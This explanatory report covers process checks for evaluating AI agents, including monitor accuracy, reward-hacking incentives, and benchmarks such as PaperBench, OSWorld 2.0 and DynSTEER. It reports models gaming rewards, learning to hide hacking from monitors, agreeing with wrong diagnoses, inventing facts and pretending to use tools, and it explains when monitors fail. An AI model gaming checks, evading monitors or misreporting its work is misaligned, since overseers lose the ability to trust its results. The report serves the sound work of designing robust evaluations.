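Accuracy affects whether hacking pays. In this test, a model earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it. An honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

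hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

If the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%, hacking yields more reward than honest attempts. If the problems are easier and honest attempts succeed half the time, the threshold falls to 75%. This is consistent with the study's finding that, without a monitor, models learned to hack in every run on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

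The calculation treats the monitor's errors as random. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy. A real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistakes, so training against it can teach a model to hide its hacking instead of stopping.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, light or rare penalties failed to stop the hacking, but the heaviest penalty, which grew as the monitor rated hacking more likely, left 40% of runs with a model that gave only incorrect answers. They had more success with stronger judges, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems. For probes, they recommend leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them.

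Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other settings. In one, the model could earn a reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An improved judge lowered the rate of this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and did not harm performance. In the other, the model could earn more reward by filling biographies with invented facts. An improved judge lowered the rate of this behaviour by 86 points, but an improved probe lowered it by only 9. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful design of tasks and rewards.

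### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers should keep some checks for evaluation only. In Choudhury's experiment, the success rate exposed the problem because the agent was training on the process score. If developers reward every check, they lose this way of noticing that the agent has learned to satisfy the checks without doing the task.

A check held back from training also needs to differ in kind from the checks used in training. In the runs Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second LLM judge is therefore a weak safeguard, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

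For the running task, a developer could reward the milestone messages and the final answer, and hold out the direct test of the saved model for evaluation. People could also read a random sample of runs. If the reward rises while the held-out results get worse, the developer should stop training and find out what the agent has learned.

A reserved check can still become less reliable through adaptive overfitting if developers keep using it to choose between versions of an agent, so it is safer to use one reserved check for these decisions and another for the published score. Developers should also state which checks they used in training, since a high landmark score means much less if the agent was rewarded for reaching the same landmarks.

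## Why process checks are costly to build for open-ended tasks

An evaluator who keeps separate checks for training and for measurement has to pay for both sets. The price is modest for short tasks with a clear end. SUPER's expert solutions, for example, cost about $130 each, for roughly four hours of an expert's time. Writing the checks for one open-ended task can take weeks, because the task has many good methods and people may not agree on when it is finished.

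Evaluators can't yet reuse much of one another's work. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, finds no shared standard for scoring an agent's process.

### Where the money goes

The cost of a set of process checks has five parts:

total cost = tasks × (reference solution + choice of checks + tests of the checks + repairs) + runs × grading

Testing shows whether the checks accept other valid ways of doing the task. The checks need repair when a website, software package or policy changes. Grading is the only part of the work that grows with the number of runs, so it matters most to developers who use checks as training rewards and have to grade every run.

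Fixing a configuration error and writing a research paper are near the two ends of the range:

| Cost | Fixing a configuration error | Writing a research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months, and another expert might have studied a different question |
| Choice of checks | A few signs, such as the right library version | Hundreds of judgements about design, code, analysis and argument |
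| Tests on other valid routes | A few routes, such as installing an older library or editing the code that calls it | Far too many routes to list |
| Grading one run | Seconds for a program | Hours for an expert, or an LLM judge that itself needs testing |
| Repairs | Save a copy of the environment with fixed package versions | Revise the checks as data, tools and the field itself change |

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of choices. If fixing the error involves two choices with two acceptable options each, an evaluator can try all four combinations. A research project with 20 choices and three acceptable options for each has about 3.5 billion combinations.

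Process checks are also harder to test when a task has no agreed correct result. If an agent on SUPER reports the right number but misses a landmark, the evaluator has good reason to suspect the landmark. When the output is a research paper, there is no reference answer to show whether an unusual run succeeded, so an expert has to assess the run before the evaluator can tell whether the check is sound.

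*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows how much testing a careful team does even when tasks have a definite end. It contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, with a median length of 1.6 hours for a skilled person. A coding agent first writes tests of the scoring rules. Two people then do each task independently, which would take about 350 hours in total if every task took the median time. Several leading models also attempt each task, and the team reads their runs to find correct work that lost points and ways to earn points without doing the task. For example, a check that covers only the stops on a route would accept driving directions when the user asked for a walking route.

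The team also built its own copies of 31 websites because changes to the live sites would have broken the tasks. This takes a lot of work at the start but avoids repeated repairs.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark for replicating machine-learning research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and must write code that reproduces the results. It can search the web but not use the authors' code.

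Each paper has a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. Two research engineers wrote the first draft, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it. Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. OpenAI contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. These 20 authors also clarified details that their papers had left unclear, and the agent receives these clarifications. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

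At the top of the tree is a general requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The branches divide it into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These smallest items, called leaves, are either passed or failed. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them, of three kinds:

| Kind of leaf | What it asks | Number | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
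| Code development | Does the code seem to implement this part correctly? | 3,674 | 0.72 |
| Execution | Did this experiment run? | 4,076 | 0.82 |
| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper? | 566 | 0.94 |

F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. It falls when the judge wrongly gives or withholds a pass.

The total number of rubric leaves makes the benchmark look more varied than it is. One paper's rubric accounts for 1,963 of them, and 1,815 of those check whether particular experiments ran. The shortest rubric has 69 leaves.

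Every item in the tree has a weight for its importance, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the items below it:

branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A rubric score is a weighted average, so it depends on the weights chosen. Suppose a rubric has a method branch with a weight of 3 and a results branch with a weight of 1. An agent that passes three of the four equally weighted items in the method branch and none in the results branch scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, or 56%. If the branches had equal weights, the same work would score 37.5%. Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. The scores are therefore better for comparing agents than for measuring how much of a paper an agent replicated.

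Before grading, a program runs the agent's code on a clean machine. In early trials, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI built an LLM judge that grades each leaf separately. With o3-mini, the judge had an overall F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and cost about $66 per paper. With the larger o1 model, it scored 0.84 but cost $830. OpenAI estimated that an expert would cost $1,200 for 12 hours of work.

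The judge was least accurate on code development, where agents earned most of their credit. When o1 ran in a harness that made it use all of its time, it scored 43.3% on code development, 4.5% on execution and zero on matching results.

An o1 run cost about $400 per paper, so testing the model once on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus $1,320 for grading. If a rubric takes an assumed 50 hours at $100 an hour, writing all 20 rubrics would cost $100,000, more than ten times the combined cost of the runs and grading. These are 2025 prices, and cheaper models reduce the cost of runs and grading much more than the cost of an expert's time.

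The rubrics are also hard to test. SUPER's researchers could confirm that a known solution passed, but Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because it often contains bugs or leaves out experiments. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

### Grading the product instead of the work

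PaperBench's rubric is detailed, but it mostly grades the parts of a finished product. The judge reads the final code, the documentation and the output from the clean machine, but not the agent's trajectory, so an agent that planned carefully would get the same score as one that arrived at the same code by chance. The rubric lists earlier steps before later ones, but it doesn't specify which requirements depend on which.

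PaperBench checks the run itself mainly by searching the agent's logs for banned web addresses, such as the authors' own code repository. After people reviewed the matches, OpenAI disqualified 10 of 646 runs. The benchmark is therefore closer to partial-credit grading with one forbidden event than to a set of milestones.

This design lets agents work in any order, but it leaves some room for gaming. The judge checks whether results match using the script that starts the experiments, the log and the output files, but not the rest of the source code. A program that writes stored numbers during the rerun might earn the points for matching results, though it should lose others for missing code. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes.

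Replication is also easier to grade than original research because the existing paper's results define the end point and its author can say which choices mattered. Someone grading original research has neither guide and must also decide whether the question was worth asking. PaperBench's costs are probably near the low end for research of this size.

### Checks that penalise good methods

Checks taken from one expert's run can turn that expert's habits into requirements, so an agent may lose points for a method that is just as good.

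Small error rates add up when a run has to pass every check. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 5% of valid runs, independently of the others. With three checks, 86% of valid runs pass them all. With 27, about the average number per task in *OSWorld 2.0*, only 25% do. Averaging the check results instead would lower the score of valid runs by 5% on average, so partial credit is less sensitive to faulty checks than a requirement to pass every one.

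*OSWorld 2.0* avoids some of the problem by applying its checks to the final state, in no fixed order. The price is that the score says little about how the agent got there. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, try to keep ordered milestones while allowing more than one route. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the instructions, the starting state and the list of tools, and drafts six plans that use different strategies. It never sees a reference solution.
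2. A program discards any plan that names a tool that doesn't exist or contains a circular order of steps.
3. The program keeps the milestones, and the arrows between them, that appear in a majority of the remaining plans.
4. As the agent works, the program looks only for milestones whose prerequisites are complete. It then evaluates the whole stretch of work that led to each one.

With six valid plans, a step must appear in at least four to become a milestone. Suppose four plans get a phone number by searching the contacts and two get it from old messages. The contact search becomes a milestone, and an agent that reads the old messages instead will miss that milestone. If the plans had split three to three, neither step would have become a milestone. A majority vote excludes steps that appear in only one plan, but it can still penalise an agent for using a less common method.

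Shi and colleagues compared their automatic milestones with ToolSandbox's expert ones and found an F1 of 82.9% for tool calls. When the method named a forbidden event, it was right 91.8% of the time. But it found only 75.3% of the events on the experts' list, so an evaluator who relied on it would not check for about a quarter of them. Agreement with one expert graph is only indirect evidence that the method accepts other routes. Scoring valid runs that took unusual routes would test this directly.

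DynSTEER raised "discriminability" by 85% on ToolSandbox and 164% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with scoring the whole run at once. Discriminability measures how far apart the models' average scores are, so a method that was unfair to one model could also raise it. Most of the gain seems to come from a separate feature, early stopping, which ends runs that look hopeless. On a sample of 100 ToolSandbox scenarios, discriminability was 0.0228 for whole-run scoring, 0.0286 for DynSTEER without early stopping, and 0.0528 for DynSTEER with it.

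Based on recorded runs, early stopping would have saved 17.7% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro. Two-thirds of the stops on SWE-bench Pro came from a rule that ends a run after 16 observations without a new milestone. This rule could stop an agent that is on a valid route the graph leaves out, because that agent looks the same as one that is stuck.

DynSTEER also saves money by using its strongest judges only where an agent is doing badly or the scores are uncertain. It uses simple rules for the rest, so the number of LLM calls equalled 7% to 21% of the number of agent steps. But agents often start to cheat after working honestly for a while, and an agent with good scores so far would get only the weakest check.

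DynSTEER ranked the four tested models differently from whole-run scoring. It reversed the order of one of the six model pairs on ToolSandbox and two on SWE-bench Pro, and no independent evidence shows which order is right. The SWE-bench Pro results cover only 39 of the 100 tasks the researchers sampled. They had to drop the rest because the software environments would not load, which is a small example of the work that upkeep requires.

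### Letting a model write the first draft

A language model can draft subgoals in seconds for people to correct. In Wang and colleagues' *OSWorld-Pro*, drafting them this way saved only a small part of the work, because labelling the steps still took over 5,000 person-hours, about 16 per task. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), an agent compares recorded runs and drafts the checks, then two experts review the drafts independently and settle their disagreements together.

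*Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, gives the model a larger role by having it write both the tasks and their checks, about six per task. An LLM judge then applies the checks to the agent's screenshots and actions. The researchers chose this method because rules for such long tasks were hard to write by hand. But a model that overlooks a valid route when writing a task will probably also overlook it when writing the checks.

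Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were very good at summarising papers but could not write a reliable rubric alone. The models' rubrics were also so complex that people found them hard to review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *OSWorld 2.0* still reported problems with model-proposed tasks in 2026. These tasks had unrealistic files, combined unrelated operations and overlooked valid solutions, which made reward hacking easier. The project used the proposals only for ideas, and its own annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks.

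A reviewer can easily delete a bad check but may not notice a missing one. DynSTEER's lists of forbidden events have this weakness. A missing check also poses a greater gaming risk than a bad one.

Experts may still be the better choice when quality is partly a matter of taste. In *LH-Bench* (2026), four experienced engineers wrote the process checks for turning visual designs into working web pages. They tied each check to something a grader can observe in the transcript or the files, which makes the checks easier to apply but not easier to write.

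Evaluators can also skip the reference solution and check very little. SUPER's automatic tasks, for example, test only whether a script runs for ten seconds.

### Learning checks from successful runs

An evaluator can compare several successful runs to find which steps matter, instead of asking an expert. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, merge two to ten runs into one graph and look for states that every path passes through. The program treats a loading screen as optional if it appears in only some of the runs. This requirement resembles the strict definition of a landmark in planning, except that "every path" covers only the recorded runs.

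After learning from three runs, the program correctly sorted 25 others into 14 failures and 11 successes. All of them came from one artificial test of a code editor extension, and most of the failures happened simply because the extension was missing. Runs of open-ended tasks will be much harder to sort.

A few runs can easily miss a valid route. If a share q of honest agents use the route, the chance that all n recorded runs miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a route that one agent in five uses, that chance is 51% with three runs and 11% with ten.

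Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to coding agents in *AgentLens*. They found that a reference built from a few runs can penalise valid strategies, while one built from many becomes too permissive. They settled on five successful runs per task, but only 47 of their 60 tasks had that many, even with 2,614 runs by eight models. The method therefore can't be used on the hardest tasks, where a measure of partial progress would be most useful.

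In one study, 122 of 1,136 successful runs received a low process score and the label "Lucky Passes". According to the study's own analysis, 15 of the 122 had used a different valid approach, so about one in eight of these low scores was undeserved.

Learning from successful runs also weakens resistance to gaming. Sahoo and colleagues allow any passing run into the reference and do not count behaviour found in the reference as waste. If the reference includes a run that passed by gaming the benchmark, the check may approve the same trick in later runs. Another 41 of their Lucky Passes were incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were weak. An evaluator can audit the runs before using them, but that requires some of the expert labour the method was meant to save.

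### A checklist study with 20 tasks

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, a position paper at the language-technology conference EACL, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should come with a checklist for the process. They tested the idea with 99 yes-or-no questions for 15 of GAIA's research tasks and 34 for five new tasks, or about seven questions per task.

One new task asks how many points Formula 1 drivers over the age of 28 scored in a certain race. The agent first has to identify the race from a remark that a driver made at the previous one. The checklist asks, among other things, whether the agent looked up the season's calendar, named the right race and used code to add up the points. An LLM judge reads the whole run and answers each question. The results on the GAIA tasks were:

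| Agent | Checklist questions passed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.1% | 33.3% |
| o3-mini | 51.9% | 40.0% |

o3-mini answered one more task correctly than GPT-4.1 mini but passed far fewer checks. It often skipped steps or pretended to use a tool. On the Formula 1 task, GPT-4.1 mini followed the procedure almost perfectly and got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 got it right but lost points for adding up the numbers without running code.

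That penalty would be unfair in a test of ability. Gritta and colleagues defend it for critical uses such as medicine and finance, where an organisation may insist on a fixed procedure. Setting a procedure makes checks much easier to build because the evaluator no longer has to allow for other routes. The score then measures compliance, and an agent that uses a better method will score lower.

GPT-4.1, used as the judge, agreed with human annotators on 95.6% of the GAIA questions and 98.1% of the new ones. o3-mini agreed with them on only 74.1% of the new questions, and judges were less consistent when a question was ambiguous.

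People still had to write the checklists. Gritta and colleagues consider this work infeasible to automate and warn that checklists need regular review as tools and websites change. They suggest writing the checklist along with the task, since annotators often record the intermediate steps anyway to verify the answer. Their study supports this for long tasks with one short answer, but it did not test tasks without an agreed end point, where the intermediate steps are also open to dispute.

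### Spending less on grading

Switching to a cheaper LLM judge works best when the question is simple. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the small GPT-5.6 Luna model cost about 5 cents per run at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 82 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna was right 91.2% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to Sol's 94.1%. On whether a step made progress, Luna scored only 52.8, compared with 74.7 for Sol.

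The judge needs testing as well. People spent roughly 800 hours labelling runs for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-use agents. Evaluators can reuse such labels to test many judges, but the results may not reliably predict a judge's accuracy on different tasks. The labels also don't show whether an agent could deliberately mislead the judge.

Grading fewer requirements also saves money. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that grades only the code, without running it. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, and the agent doesn't need a GPU. But o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its results on the two were only loosely correlated (0.48). Code-Dev also drops the comparison with the paper's results, which the judge graded most accurately, so code that looks right but doesn't work can earn full marks.

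OpenAI also tried merging all the requirements below the third level of the tree, so the judge gave each group a single score. This cut the cost of grading tenfold and barely changed the score of the one submission reported, but the team saw poor results in other cases.

Evaluators can also shorten the runs, but they now risk missing many successful solutions. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small part of Code-Dev and stopped agents after an hour, because the agents in PaperBench had improved little after that. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where agents have three hours for each command-line task, 42% of successful solutions came after the first hour. A one-hour limit would have reordered the models in the middle of the ranking.

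Finally, an evaluator can run cheap checks on every run and pay for detailed ones on a sample. At OpenAI's estimate of $1,200 per attempt, having experts grade five of 20 PaperBench attempts would cost $6,000 instead of $24,000. A random sample is useful for estimating how often the cheap checks are wrong, but it can easily miss rare cheating. If 1% of runs are gamed, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The evaluator also cannot correct the scores of runs that nobody read. Adding every run that the cheap checks flagged would catch more cheating, but the evaluator should leave those added runs out when estimating how common cheating is.
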